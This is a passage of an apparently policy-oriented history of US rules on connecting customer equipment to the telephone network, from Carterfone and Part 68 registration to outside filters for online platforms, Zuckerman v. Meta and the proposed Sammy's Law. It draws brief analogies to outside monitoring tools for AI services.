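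A manufacturer's equipment had to meet published limits and also send its signal through the telephone company's device. If someone could check that the equipment met the limits, the device would add little protection. The FCC eventually took this view when it adopted the standards that replaced the connecting arrangement.

### What it meant for modem makers

A modem converts a computer's data into signals that a telephone line can carry, and converts them back at the other end. AT&T already let customers use other companies' modems on leased lines, but they had to rent Bell's Dataphone for ordinary dialled calls. The new tariffs opened the market for modems used on dialled calls to other companies.

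AT&T announced that it would charge $10 to install the data access arrangement and $2 a month to use it, and the rent ran from $2 to $4 a month. The loss of functions was a bigger problem than the price. At first the arrangement could not dial or answer automatically, so someone had to make every connection by hand. Bell's own modems could dial and answer automatically, and they needed no arrangement. An automatic version arrived in mid-1970, and by January 1972 more than 10,000 arrangements were in use, about half of them still manual, according to History of Computer Communications.

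Some manufacturers were already selling their modems to telephone companies. A telephone company could supply one of these modems without the arrangement, but a customer who bought the same modem from its maker had to use the arrangement. AT&T explained that it maintained the equipment it supplied, whereas a customer might neglect his own, and a short circuit could then send a dangerous voltage down the line.

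Neglected equipment can be dangerous, but AT&T did not have to supply the protection. Dittberner Associates, a consulting firm that studied the question for the FCC in 1970, concluded that manufacturers could easily build the protective circuits into their own products. In late 1971 AT&T nevertheless proposed to require data access arrangements on leased lines too, where it faced the most competition from independent modems, and to lower the rent on its own modems.

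Companies that depended on the arrangement could not redesign it, buy a cheaper one elsewhere or add the functions it lacked. An AI provider would gain similar power over outside monitors if it let them connect only through an interface that it designed and priced.

### The complaint that AT&T was presuming harm again

Many commenters, including Carter, the Justice Department, the Secretary of Defense and Bethlehem Steel, asked the FCC to reject or investigate the new tariffs. Objectors argued that the rule on control signalling barred every customer-owned dial, whether or not it did harm. They called this an "a priori assumption of harm", which the FCC had just found unreasonable in Carter's case.

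The FCC answered that they had misread its decision. It said the decision let customers connect devices to the telephone system but not replace parts of that system, which included the telephone itself. The Carterfone fit this description, since its users kept the company's telephone. The same distinction separates a filter that works alongside an AI provider's app from an outside client that replaces it.

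But the distinction does not show that replacing a part would hurt anyone. The FCC admitted it was "in no position to determine" how far customers should be able to supply their own signalling equipment. It let the tariffs take effect without approving them and told its staff to hold informal technical conferences on what should change.

Johnson dissented. He thought the rule violated the spirit of the Carterfone decision and wanted a formal hearing, in which AT&T would have to answer each objection on the record. He wrote that although the FCC said it was not approving the tariffs, Bell was free to do business under them until it chose to change them or the FCC began formal proceedings. He also expected the telephone companies and their large customers to be well represented at the conferences, but not ordinary people who wanted to buy their own telephones.

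The Justice Department asked the FCC to reconsider. It argued that the telephone companies had the burden of justifying a general prohibition and should do so in a public investigation. The FCC refused in August 1969, in a second *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* order. It replied that even if the companies did bear the burden, they would also bear it in informal proceedings.

By then nearly eight months had passed without a conference. The chairman, Rosel Hyde, said the staff had needed the time to enlist experts from the National Academy of Sciences, because the FCC had little technical expertise. Johnson dissented again. He argued that a regulator's delay in authorising a competing product lets the established company hold off competition until it has had time to adapt.

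### What a jury made of AT&T's motives

Litton, an electronics company, entered the market for business telephone systems in 1971. These were mainly private branch exchanges (PBXs), which are switchboards connecting the telephones within an organisation, and smaller systems in which one telephone had buttons for reaching several others. Litton left the market early in 1974 and sued AT&T in 1976. It accused AT&T of trying to shut out competitors by requiring the connecting arrangement and by opposing its replacement with certification against technical standards.

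Litton claimed that the requirement added 8 to 20 percent to its customers' costs for a PBX and 18 to 35 percent for the smaller systems. It would have shut competitors out of the household telephone market altogether, because the connecting device cost about $6 a month, while a household could rent a whole telephone from Bell for about $1.25.

Litton also told the jury about two Atlanta hotels with the same brand of PBX. One hotel leased its PBX from AT&T, which had bought it from the manufacturer, and needed no connecting arrangement. The other hotel had bought its PBX directly, and AT&T required a connecting arrangement.

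AT&T's internal papers did it the most damage. In early 1968 its managers asked a task force for the strongest possible case against customer ownership of telephone equipment. The task force reported that a company-supplied interface would be a "redundant, artificial and economic barrier" and recommended approving equipment by type instead. In 1972 an AT&T director told management that the company had been unable to produce evidence of harm to anyone, even though unauthorised equipment had spread, and advised dropping the requirement. A new chairman, John deButts, defended it and announced AT&T's opposition to certification in a September 1973 speech.

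AT&T told the FCC in 1973 that private lines with customers' equipment produced at least 50 percent more trouble reports than lines with only its own. In another survey, 8.5 percent of customers who used their own data transmitters exceeded the limits on signal power. AT&T officials conceded that these studies did not "prove anything". The trouble reports are weak evidence because they do not show what caused the trouble or whether it reached anyone else. The finding on signal power is more serious, since a strong signal can disturb other people's calls, but it supports enforcing the limits more than making everyone rent a connecting device.

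AT&T's original choice was easier to defend than its later conduct. The company said it had feared antitrust trouble if it certified competitors' products itself, and that even good equipment could do harm if badly installed. The National Academy of Sciences partly supported AT&T in 1970, finding that either connecting arrangements or properly enforced certification could protect the network.

But AT&T also failed to supply the device it required. In New England it missed the due date for 76 percent of customers' requests, by an average of ten days. In 1972 an Ohio Bell executive asked how the company could keep requiring a device it was unable to provide.

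After eight days of deliberation, the jury found that AT&T had illegally monopolised the market. It found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith, delayed supplying connecting arrangements, and acted unfairly over the sale of wiring inside customers' buildings. The jurors had not agreed on whether AT&T had filed the 1968 tariffs in bad faith, but after the judge asked them to try again, they found that it had. They rejected Litton's two conspiracy claims.

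The jury awarded Litton $91,990,000 for its losses as a competitor and $268,243 for its losses as a customer. Antitrust law triples such damages, so the trial judge, Conner, recorded a judgment of $276,774,729 (*Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*, 1985).

On appeal, AT&T argued that the law protected its attempts to persuade the FCC, even if it had hoped to hurt competitors. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in February 1983. Two of the three judges, including Oakes, held that AT&T had made the decision to require the device "in the AT & T boardroom, not at the FCC", and that filing it as a tariff did not turn it into a request to the government. All three agreed that the protection did not in any case cover baseless claims made to delay a ruling.

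The judges had to read the evidence in Litton's favour and ask whether a reasonable jury could have reached these findings, so they did not decide for themselves whether AT&T had acted in bad faith. The size of the loss was less certain than AT&T's motives. AT&T blamed Litton's failure on Litton's poor products and a bribery scandal among Litton's sales staff. Litton's own damages expert tried to separate the effect of the connecting device from that of AT&T's pricing and marketing, but gave up.

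The FCC had ruled on the requirement well before the jury did. In November 1975 it found the tariffs "unnecessarily restrictive" and unjustly discriminatory, and began to replace them with published standards. Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the change in the Fourth Circuit in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) and lost. Even so, History of Computer Communications reports that 1,160,000 connecting arrangements were in use in July 1978, ten years after the Carterfone decision.

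## Part 68, 1970 to the 2000s: published limits in place of the owner's consent

The FCC let AT&T require a protective connecting arrangement on customers' equipment without deciding whether the network needed one. To find out, Bernard Strassburg's Common Carrier Bureau asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, whether telephone companies had to supply the connecting arrangements and the equipment that sent control signals, what standards could govern connection, and how to administer them. The Academy's panel of fifteen, chaired by Lewis Billig of the research organisation MITRE, answered in *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970).

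The panel concluded that uncontrolled connection would harm the network. It investigated protection against four hazards:

- Hazardous voltage, which could injure telephone workers or damage equipment.
- Excessive signal power, which could spill over into other people's calls.
- Line imbalance. A telephone line is a pair of wires, and interference largely cancels out if the two are electrically alike. A device that upsets the balance can cause hum and disturb neighbouring lines.
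- Improper control signals, which could misdirect calls or corrupt bills.

The panel also found that the signal limits in AT&T's tariff had a sound technical basis. AT&T had therefore been right about the dangers, but the panel did not accept that only the telephone company could guard against them. It found that engineers could specify the harms and safeguards clearly enough for "people with normal technical competencies" to follow. An outside manufacturer could build to that specification, and someone other than AT&T could check the result.

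The panel considered two remedies sufficient, alone or together: the connecting arrangement, and a properly enforced programme of standards and certification that covered installation and maintenance as well as the equipment itself. It saw no technical reason why either would significantly restrict innovation, and thought certification would give users more room to innovate. It left the choice to the FCC because that depended on economic and social questions. The panel included a vice president of Bell Laboratories and an assistant vice president of AT&T, so its acceptance of certification is harder to dismiss as the view of AT&T's competitors.

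In June 1972 the FCC opened a joint proceeding with state regulators to decide what should replace the connecting arrangement, if anything. It adopted a registration programme in late 1975. AT&T appealed, and the FCC postponed the first starting date from June 1976 to June 1977, according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*. ("CPE" is customer premises equipment, the industry's term for telephones, switchboards and modems at the customer's end of the line.)

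### From published limits to a registered device

The programme's rules are known as Part 68, after their place in the federal regulations. They originally ran to 112 pages. The FCC's *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network* gives the rules as they stood in October 1997, when the FCC still registered equipment itself.

Part 68 depends on its definition of harm. The 2026 text, *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network* in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists electrical hazards to telephone workers, damage to the company's equipment, malfunction of its billing equipment, and worse service for other people. "Other people" excludes the user of the device and the person at the other end of the call. This matches the Hush-A-Phone ruling, since a muffled voice affects only those two. But it also excludes anyone secretly recorded on a call, so a device could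 pass every test in Part 68 and still invade that person's privacy. That is why the warning tone for recorders needed its own rule.

The first step was to publish limits that anyone could test against. For example, no conceivable failure of a device may put more than 70 volts on the telephone line for longer than one second, apart from the voltages used for control signals. American household voltage peaks at about 170 volts, so a device that let it through to the line would fail the test.

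Another test checks the insulation. The tester applies a voltage between the telephone connections and the exposed metal of the case, raises it to 1,000 volts over 30 seconds and holds it there for a minute. The current may not exceed 10 milliamperes at any point. Long cables pass some current of their own, so most connections in a system of several units get a larger allowance, given by this formula:

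10 × N + 0.13 × L milliamperes

N is the number of units connected in parallel across the line, and L is the length in metres of the cable between them. Three units with 20 metres of cable may pass 30 + 2.6 = 32.6 milliamperes, a limit the manufacturer can work out without asking the telephone company.

Equipment must meet the limits both before and after rough treatment. Testers drop a telephone handset 18 times from a height of 150 centimetres onto tiled concrete. They move the equipment between 65 and −40 degrees Celsius, and imitate lightning with surges of 800 and 1,500 volts. The tests may destroy the device, but it must still be safe for the network. The rules allow an exception for protective circuits that divert a surge to earth and leave the line unbalanced, if the device then becomes noticeably unusable or gives a warning, so that the user disconnects or repairs it quickly.

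Next, the manufacturer applied to the FCC for registration. The application included test results, photographs and a circuit diagram of the parts that kept the device within the limits. The FCC published a guide to acceptable tests, but applicants could use other methods if they described them fully and the FCC accepted them. The manufacturer registered a model, not each unit, and guaranteed that every unit it sold would comply.

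The FCC announced each application publicly and waited at least five days before granting it. Anyone could comment, including a telephone company, but the company had no veto. The FCC had to grant registration if it found that the equipment would meet the limits, and it had to give reasons for a refusal. It no longer asked whether the public needed the product, as it had in Harry Tuttle's case.

A manufacturer could also register a protective circuit as a separate device, and customers could connect unregistered equipment through it. This kept the idea behind the connecting arrangement, but the telephone company no longer controlled who made the device. If a product was registered because it contained a registered protective circuit, the manufacturer could redesign the rest without notifying the FCC, as long as the circuit and its connections stayed the same.

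### Connecting it, and disconnecting it

A registered device carried a label with its registration number and a rating for its ringer. The manufacturer had to give it a standard plug, and the rules specified the matching jack. A customer could therefore buy a telephone in a shop and plug it in. The customer did not need the telephone company's consent but, if asked, had to tell the company which line the device was on and what the label said.

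The telephone company also had to supply, on request, any technical information that a device needed to work with its network and that the rules did not already contain. It could change the network when its business reasonably required this. If a change was likely to make a customer's equipment incompatible or materially affect its use, the company had to give the customer enough written notice to keep their service uninterrupted. This notice reduced the risk that Nicholas Johnson had left with equipment owners in the Carterfone decision, although they might still have to pay for alterations. The 2026 version of this section of the rules no longer contains the notice requirement.

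The rules also dealt with AT&T's old worry about divided responsibility for faults. Manufacturers had to tell customers to unplug the device when they had trouble on the line, a test that often shows which side of the jack the fault is on. If the device was faulty, the customer had to stop using it until someone fixed it.

The telephone company could cut off service temporarily if a device harmed the network, or if the company reasonably determined that harm was imminent. It had to warn the customer first where practicable. Otherwise it could act at once, if that was reasonable in the circumstances, and then had to do three things:

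- tell the customer promptly;
- give the customer a chance to correct the problem; and
- inform the customer of the right to complain to the FCC.

The old tariff let the company cut off a customer for attaching something without permission, but Part 68 allowed disconnection only for actual or imminent harm. The company still made the first judgment, which is sensible when there is a dangerous voltage on the line and waiting for a regulator could get someone hurt. The narrow grounds for disconnection and the opportunity to challenge it afterwards protected the customer.

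The FCC could also revoke the registration of a model that caused harm or that the manufacturer had registered through misrepresentation. The manufacturer usually had 30 days to respond to a notice. If the FCC revoked the registration, the manufacturer had to take reasonable steps to tell buyers to stop using the equipment, and it could not apply again for the same product for six months.

Installation was harder to regulate than equipment, because the FCC could not test every building's wiring in advance. For large systems with wiring that lacked full protection, the rules required an experienced supervisor, and the telephone company had to receive a sworn statement ten days before the work. The installer then lifted a handset, listened for hum, checked for a dial tone and dialled a digit to see whether the tone stopped. During installation the telephone company could have up to 5 percent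 of the concealed wiring pulled out for inspection. After a failed test or actual harm, it could demand to see all the concealed wiring that might reasonably have caused the trouble.

### Adding up ringers and limiting signals

Some problems arise only when several individually harmless devices share a line. Each traditional telephone bell draws some of the ringing current from the exchange, so if a line has too many bells, some may not ring. The label on a registered device therefore gave its ringer equivalence number, a rating of its demand for ringing current, and the telephone company had to tell customers on request how many ringers a line could support.

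Suppose a line can support a total rating of 4 (the numbers here are invented). A household has two telephones rated 1.2 each and an answering machine rated 0.7, for a total of 3.1. A third telephone rated 1.2 would bring the total to 4.3, so the household would have to disconnect something or buy a telephone with a lower rating. The FCC could not have prevented this overload by testing each product separately, but the label let customers add up the ratings themselves.

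Signal power posed a different problem because the right limit depends on the line. A signal weakens on its way to the exchange, so a modem on a long line can safely send a stronger signal than one on a short line. For some types of data equipment, the telephone company measured the loss on the customer's line and fitted the jack with a matching resistor, which controlled how strongly the equipment transmitted. The signal could then reach the maximum allowed at the exchange but not exceed it.

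AT&T's 1968 tariff limited signals arriving at the exchange to 12 decibels below one milliwatt. Under the same limit, a modem on a line that loses 4 decibels could transmit at 8 decibels below one milliwatt, or about 0.16 milliwatts. On a line that loses 10 decibels, it could transmit at 2 decibels below, or about 0.63 milliwatts. Both signals would reach the exchange at the same strength. The telephone company still helped make the connection safe by measuring the line and fitting a standard jack, but it had no say over whose modem the customer used.

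### The states object

The strongest opposition to letting customers attach their own equipment came from state regulators, who were more concerned about local telephone rates than about electrical harm to the network. They told the courts that they let telephone companies charge more than cost for switchboards, business telephones and extension telephones so that the surplus could keep basic home service cheap. If customers bought this equipment elsewhere, the surplus would shrink.

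North Carolina's utilities commission proposed to ban customers from connecting their own equipment unless they used it only with facilities separate from those for calls within the state. Nebraska's attorney general advised that FCC rulings did not control equipment used for calls within Nebraska. Either position could have defeated the federal policy, since almost nobody would buy one telephone for local calls and another for long distance. In 1974 the FCC declared that its rules prevailed, and North Carolina, other regulators and the telephone companies appealed.

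The Communications Act gives the FCC authority over interstate service but not over facilities for service within a state, and a telephone is used for both. In April 1976 the Fourth Circuit ruled for the FCC by two votes to one. Judge William Hastie wrote that states could regulate local matters that were separable from interstate communication and did not substantially affect it, but could not block equipment that the FCC allowed on the national network. He noted that the FCC had claimed authority over equipment used for both kinds of service since its 1947 decision on recorders, and that Congress had not overridden this claim when it amended the Act in 1971.

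The second case challenged the registration programme itself. The objectors pointed out that customers used their equipment for local calls more than 97 percent of the time. They also argued that the FCC had no power to regulate independent manufacturers and had not studied how the programme would affect telephone rates. In March 1977 the Fourth Circuit again ruled for the FCC. It held that manufacturers were free not to register, since their customers could still use a connecting arrangement. It also accepted that registration applied to the telephone companies' own new equipment, so the companies had to meet the same limits as their competitors.

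The judges disagreed about the costs. Bell first estimated that including the telephone companies' equipment would cost $300 million in the first year, then lowered the estimate to $94 million after the FCC changed the programme. By the companies' own figures, simplifying the requirements saved about $250 million. The national association of state regulators estimated that wider use of customers' equipment would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980.

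The majority replied that the last estimate concerned the 1969 policy of letting customers connect their own equipment. Registration only removed the connecting arrangement, which the telephone companies had always said they rented out at cost, so they would lose no profit on it. Judge H. Emory Widener, who dissented in both cases, thought this unrealistic. He wrote that few people would buy a telephone if they also had to rent a protective device, so the lack of losses up to then showed little about what would happen once the device was no longer required.

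Widener had the stronger argument on this point. Renting a connecting device cost a household far more than renting a telephone from Bell, so removing the device was bound to open a market that had barely existed. But lost revenue is a different kind of harm from a dangerous voltage. The majority observed that states could still subsidise home service without banning other companies' telephones, either by charging businesses more for their lines or by asking the legislature for the money.

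The FCC also offered relief to any telephone company that could show direct, substantial and immediate economic injury to its system and detriment to the public interest. This placed the burden of proof on the company seeking an exception. The Supreme Court declined to review either North Carolina ruling.

### Puerto Rico and the proposals in Congress

A publicly owned telephone company tested the policy further. In 1974 Puerto Rico's government bought the island's main telephone company, which, according to arguments in the case, had neglected the network under private ownership. The company then refused to connect switchboards from private suppliers. Comtronics, which sold them, complained to the FCC.

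The Puerto Rico Telephone Company said the legislature had given it a monopoly over such equipment so that it could develop the island's service, and that calls within Puerto Rico brought in five times as much revenue as interstate ones. The First Circuit upheld the FCC's order to permit the connections in *Puerto Rico Telephone Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The court said every subscriber was entitled to have the conditions of access to the interstate network judged by federal standards, however rarely the subscriber made interstate calls.

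But the judges said that the FCC had to take the island's needs into account, by weighing whether a monopoly would help develop the telephone service against the customer's right to use equipment that did no public harm. The FCC had asked for economic information under 18 headings and left the company free to apply again for an exemption. The company needed evidence that the ban served its worthy purpose, even though it was publicly owned.

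In 1976 the Bell System also backed a bill in Congress, the Consumer Communications Reform Act, which would have given the states authority over customers' equipment. Congress did not pass it. In March 1977 Paul Henson, chairman of the independent telephone company United Telecommunications, proposed a compromise to a Senate subcommittee, under which every basic single-line service would include one telephone that the telephone company owned and maintained. History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* reports that he cited safety, low local rates and the company's responsibility for end-to-end service.

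With one company telephone always on the line, a repairman would have had known equipment to test with. But every household would have had to keep a company telephone, even if it already owned a good one. The FCC studied the idea at the request of the subcommittee's leaders and rejected it in August 1978.

### Private standards and suppliers' declarations

The FCC later handed much of the registration work to private organisations. Its *Amendment of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (1997) first aligned American and Canadian requirements, partly to make trade in equipment easier. Rules adopted in 1999 allowed accredited private certification bodies to approve equipment in the FCC's place. These bodies normally test one sample of each product type and later check a selection of the products they have approved.

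Under changes the FCC made in January 2001, an industry body, the Administrative Council for Terminal Attachments, now publishes the technical limits. These limits are presumed valid under the Code of Federal Regulations unless someone appeals successfully. Instead of obtaining an outside certificate, a manufacturer or importer can issue a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, in which it takes responsibility for compliance. Anyone in the United States who modifies the equipment without the responsible company's authority takes over that responsibility.

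The FCC still enforces the rules and can revoke approval, whether it came from a certification body or a supplier's declaration. A certification body may not grant exemptions, and it may not certify a product when it is unclear how the rules apply. Telephone companies must still justify disconnecting a customer by pointing to actual or imminent harm.

This arrangement is cheaper for manufacturers and can respond faster to new technology, but companies with a stake in the market can influence the limits. The right of appeal helps, but an outsider has to know that a limit is unnecessary and have the money to contest it. The FCC could take this risk more easily than in 1975 because by 2001 the industry had a quarter-century of experience with limits the FCC had written.

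### Did registered equipment harm the network?

The best-known study of faults predates registration. In 1973 the association of state regulators and 17 state commissions examined AT&T data on 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment. They concluded that such equipment had clearly reduced the quality of telephone service. The FCC reviewed the data five weeks later and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. The faults in customers' equipment could show that it was worse only if the companies' equipment had fewer. The study was also no basis for predicting how equipment would behave under registration, because the tariffs then in force generally required a connecting arrangement.

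A 1974 dispute over an answering machine offers better support for testing. The Phonemate Corporation wanted to sell a machine powered by four batteries, and AT&T insisted on a connecting arrangement. The FCC's side assumed that four batteries could not hurt anything, but History of Computer Communications reports that Phonemate had made a design error that could have caused harm in some circumstances. Only someone who examined the circuit could have known this. The parties settled quietly, and Phonemate put protective circuitry supplied by AT&T into every machine. Because this protection was inside the product, the episode also weakened the case for a separate box.

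Evidence from after 1977 is mostly indirect. The telephone network kept working as people connected millions of their own telephones and modems, so the gravest predictions were wrong. The FCC also reduced its supervision in stages, which it probably would not have done if registered equipment had often caused trouble. It had no detailed procedure for revoking registrations until 1996, although its rules had mentioned revocation years earlier. However, this evidence does not show how often faults occurred, and deregulation was popular for other reasons. Nor does the network's survival show that the limits were unnecessary, since they may have prevented the harm.

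### What the scheme cost and missed

Registration was slow to arrive. The second Fourth Circuit decision came seven years after the National Academy's report, and the connecting arrangement remained in place throughout. Even after that, customers with unregistered equipment needed protection. The number of connecting arrangements in use in July 1978 is uncertain because one chapter of History of Computer Communications gives 1,160,000 and another gives 160,000.

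The FCC exempted equipment already on the network so that people would not have to throw away working telephones. Telephones of a type directly connected by October 17, 1977 could still be installed without registration until July 1979, and could then stay connected for life unless modified. This was practical, but it favoured the telephone companies, which owned most of the telephones in use, because their old models were exempt from tests that a competitor's new model had to pass.

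The published limits also lagged behind technology. The FCC had to extend Part 68 separately to new kinds of line, adding high-speed digital lines in 1986 and ISDN, a digital telephone service, in 1996. Manufacturers faced delays too, because they had to file a new application after any change that altered the information in the old one.

Finally, some registered telephones were safe for the network but did not work with hearing aids. The original definition of harm did not cover this problem, so the FCC had to add separate requirements. From August 1989, most new telephones sold in the United States had to be compatible with hearing aids, and the rule extended to cordless telephones two years later.

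## Outside filters for online platforms, 1996 to 2026

The FCC could make telephone companies connect registered equipment because they were common carriers. The websites and social networks that spread from the 1990s onwards were not common carriers, and their owners filed no tariffs and had no general duty to accept a customer's own software. Whether someone could add a filter therefore depended on the owner's contract and technology. In 1996 Congress protected the makers of filters from lawsuits, but it did not require any website to accept their filters.

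The protection, Section 230(c)(2)(B) of the Communications Act, came out of a dispute about children and online pornography. The Senate wanted to make it a crime to send indecent material to minors. In the House, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wanted parents to block it themselves with reasonably priced software. Congress passed both measures, and in 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the criminal ban because it violated free speech. Three civil-liberties groups recount this history in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024).

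Under the clause, a company that provides an "interactive computer service" is not liable for giving others "the technical means to restrict access" to material that it or its users consider objectionable. The term includes makers of filtering software if the software also connects many users to a server. The clause fits filters that hide posts better than it fits monitors, because software that only sends a parent a copy of a post does not restrict access to it.

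### Two disputes over security software

Courts rarely hear cases about the clause, and the main decisions concern programs that protect computers from unwanted software. Zango offered free videos and games to people who agreed to see advertisements while they browsed. Kaspersky Lab's security software blocked Zango's program as adware, and Zango sued. In *Zango v. Kaspersky Lab* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Kaspersky. The court counted Kaspersky as an interactive computer service because its software fetched updates from the company's servers. It also applied the clause to a nuisance program, although Congress had been thinking mainly of pornography.

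Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried that companies would use the protection to block competitors. He imagined a web browser that hid websites critical of its maker. A similar dispute reached the Ninth Circuit ten years later in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019). Both companies sold security software, and Malwarebytes had started flagging Enigma's programs as potentially unwanted. Two of the three judges held that the clause does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. The third objected that Congress had written no such exception. The case had not gone to trial, so the judges had to assume that Enigma was right about Malwarebytes' motives.

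Filter makers therefore still have broad protection, but a lawsuit that plausibly accuses one of blocking a rival can get past the early stages. An AI company that sold a filter for other companies' chatbots would run this risk. The two decisions offer little guidance on filters that work inside someone else's service, because the Kaspersky and Malwarebytes programs ran on the customer's own computer and needed nothing from the companies they blocked.

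### The attempt to apply Carterfone to mobile phones

In his February 2007 paper *Wireless Net Neutrality*, Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, proposed extending the Carterfone rule to mobile networks. He described how American carriers disabled Wi-Fi and other features that manufacturers had built into phones, and restricted which programs customers could run. The same month Skype, whose internet calls competed with the carriers' own, asked the FCC to declare that the Carterfone rule covered mobile devices and software.

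The carriers replied that their customers could switch to a competitor, which Bell's customers could not do. They also pointed out that mobile phones share radio frequencies, so one customer's device or heavy use can worsen service for others nearby. That is a public detriment, but it is a better reason to limit interference and traffic than to let the carrier choose the software.

The FCC adopted the idea for only part of the airwaves. In July 2007 it required the buyer of one block of frequencies at an upcoming auction to let customers use the devices and applications of their choice, subject to reasonable protection of the network. Verizon bought most of that block in 2008. That April, the FCC's chairman said he would recommend rejecting Skype's petition, and the FCC never granted it. In 2012 Verizon paid $1.25 million to settle an investigation into whether it had violated the auction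 condition by blocking apps that let customers share their phone's connection with a computer. The FCC could impose that condition because it was selling a licence that carriers wanted, but social networks needed no such licence.

### Unfollow Everything and the suit against Meta

Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to use Section 230 to protect Unfollow Everything 2.0, a planned browser extension that would work inside Facebook. It would automatically unfollow all of a user's friends, groups and pages, which would empty their newsfeed, the stream of posts that Facebook's software ranks to keep people engaged. The user could then add back whatever they missed. They would also stay friends with the people they had unfollowed and could still visit their pages. Users could choose to give data to a study of how this control over their newsfeed affected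 their behaviour and well-being.

Louis Barclay, a developer living in Britain, released the first Unfollow Everything and found that his time on Facebook "decreased dramatically", as quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In 2021 Facebook (now Meta) sent him a letter demanding that he stop. Barclay took the tool down to avoid a lawsuit, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Says Challenge in Zuckerman v. Meta Cannot Go Forward Yet*. The Bell companies had scared off some Hush-A-Phone distributors in much the same way.

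Zuckerman wanted to know his legal position before taking the same risk, so he sued Meta on May 1, 2024, without releasing his tool. His lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute asked the federal court in San Francisco to declare that Section 230(c)(2)(B) protected him from civil liability, according to the institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Failing that, they wanted a ruling that the tool did not break Meta's terms of service or the federal and Californian laws against unauthorised use of computers.

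The civil-liberties groups supported him by arguing for what they call delegability, a user's ability to appoint outside software to deal with a platform. Without it, they said, a dissatisfied user can only put up with Facebook or leave, and leaving is hard for someone whose school or employer uses it. They also argued that outside tools push companies to improve. Firefox and Brave, for example, added built-in tracking protection after people had widely adopted separate ad blockers. The groups said Congress did not intend to let a platform escape Section 230 by forbidding filters in its terms of service, because the law would then offer little protection against the platform itself.

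However, a platform can still deny access to a toolmaker who is protected from lawsuits. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds*, wrote that Zuckerman was trying to use a defence against liability to gain access. He asked what a complete victory would achieve if Facebook could still block the tool or stop people from using it. A platform can block a tool without going to court. Block Party, which automatically blocked harassers on Twitter, lost the access to Twitter it depended on, and its makers relaunched it as a tool that helps people adjust their privacy settings.

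On November 22, 2024, the court dismissed the case as not ripe, meaning too early for a court to resolve, without deciding any of these questions. Zuckerman had no working prototype, so nobody knew exactly how the tool would interact with Facebook or which of Meta's terms it might break. The court wrote that the dispute "must be about this tool, not a tool", and that federal courts cannot give advice to help people decide on investments.

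This position is reasonable because the court could not tell from a plan how dangerous the finished extension would be. One that clicks "unfollow" in the user's own browser poses less danger than one that sends passwords to an outside server. But the position leaves a developer to write the software, and perhaps release it, before learning whether it is lawful. Harry Tuttle and Thomas Carter could ask the FCC to examine the telephone company's rule, whereas no agency had that power over Facebook's terms.

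The court dismissed the case without prejudice, so Zuckerman may sue again once he has finished his tool. Goldman doubted that the dismissal would end the dispute, but the Knight Institute now lists the case as concluded. Courts have still not decided whether Section 230 protects a filter that operates inside a platform against the operator's wishes.

Goldman also wondered why Zuckerman had combined the filter with a research project. He wrote that other researchers could use the same legal argument to collect data less carefully, and that this might worry a judge more than a simple unfollowing tool would.

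### Cambridge Analytica

Facebook already had experience of outside software that harmed people who had not installed it. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz app to collect data for the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people installed the app. At the time, Facebook's API also let an app collect information about the friends of anyone who installed it, such as the pages they had liked, so Kogan obtained data on as many as 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica used data he provided to build psychological profiles of voters.

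Nearly all of these people had never agreed to anything, and most could not have known about the app. The profiles probably didn't change many votes, but the people lost their privacy either way. In the terms of the Hush-A-Phone case, that loss of privacy was a public detriment.

Kogan got friends' data through Facebook's API, which the company had designed to provide it. Facebook relied on its rules to stop developers from passing the data on. When it learned in 2015 what Kogan had done, it asked for the data to be deleted and accepted written assurances that it had been. By then it had already closed off most access to friends' data. Narrower permissions would have prevented most of the harm while still letting people install apps.

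The case also gives some reason to doubt a platform's account of how well it supervises outsiders. In 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, including about data privacy and Facebook's investigation of outside app developers after the scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues* reports that the state then sought $35 billion to $40 billion in penalties. Meta replied that nobody had proved any harm and proposed $345 million to $3.45 billion.

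### How Sammy's Law would register safety software

Sammy's Law would give some outside software the right of access that Section 230 does not. Senators Jon Husted, Katie Britt and Mark Warner introduced the U.S. Senate version on March 20, 2026. It would apply to social media services that allow children under 17 and have either more than 100 million monthly users or over $1 billion in yearly revenue.

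The U.S. Senate bill would give existing platforms 180 days to build real-time APIs for safety companies. The child, or a parent if the child is under 13, could then appoint one of these companies to manage the account and receive what the child posts and is sent. The platform would have to allow data transfers at least once an hour and summarize the transferred data for whoever appointed the company. Access would continue until that person withdrew it, the account closed, the company withdrew or lost its registration, or the child turned 17. A change in custody could also end it.

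Before using the API, a safety company would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency. Among other things, it would have to show that:

- no company under the control of a listed foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, operates it;
- it uses the data only to protect children from harm and does not sell it;
- it has reasonable security and explains clearly what it collects; and
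- it deletes data within five days of receiving it, apart from what it has disclosed under the bill's rules.

The company could alert parents to signs of 14 dangers, including suicide, eating disorders, violence, fraud and sexual abuse. It would have to try to disclose only what a reasonable parent needs to understand the problem. A parent could receive these alerts even if a teenager had appointed the company. The company could keep the disclosed material until the family asked it to delete it, the child turned 17 or the FTC cancelled its registration. One clause of the bill gives the company five days to delete the child's data after a family withdraws, and another gives it 15.

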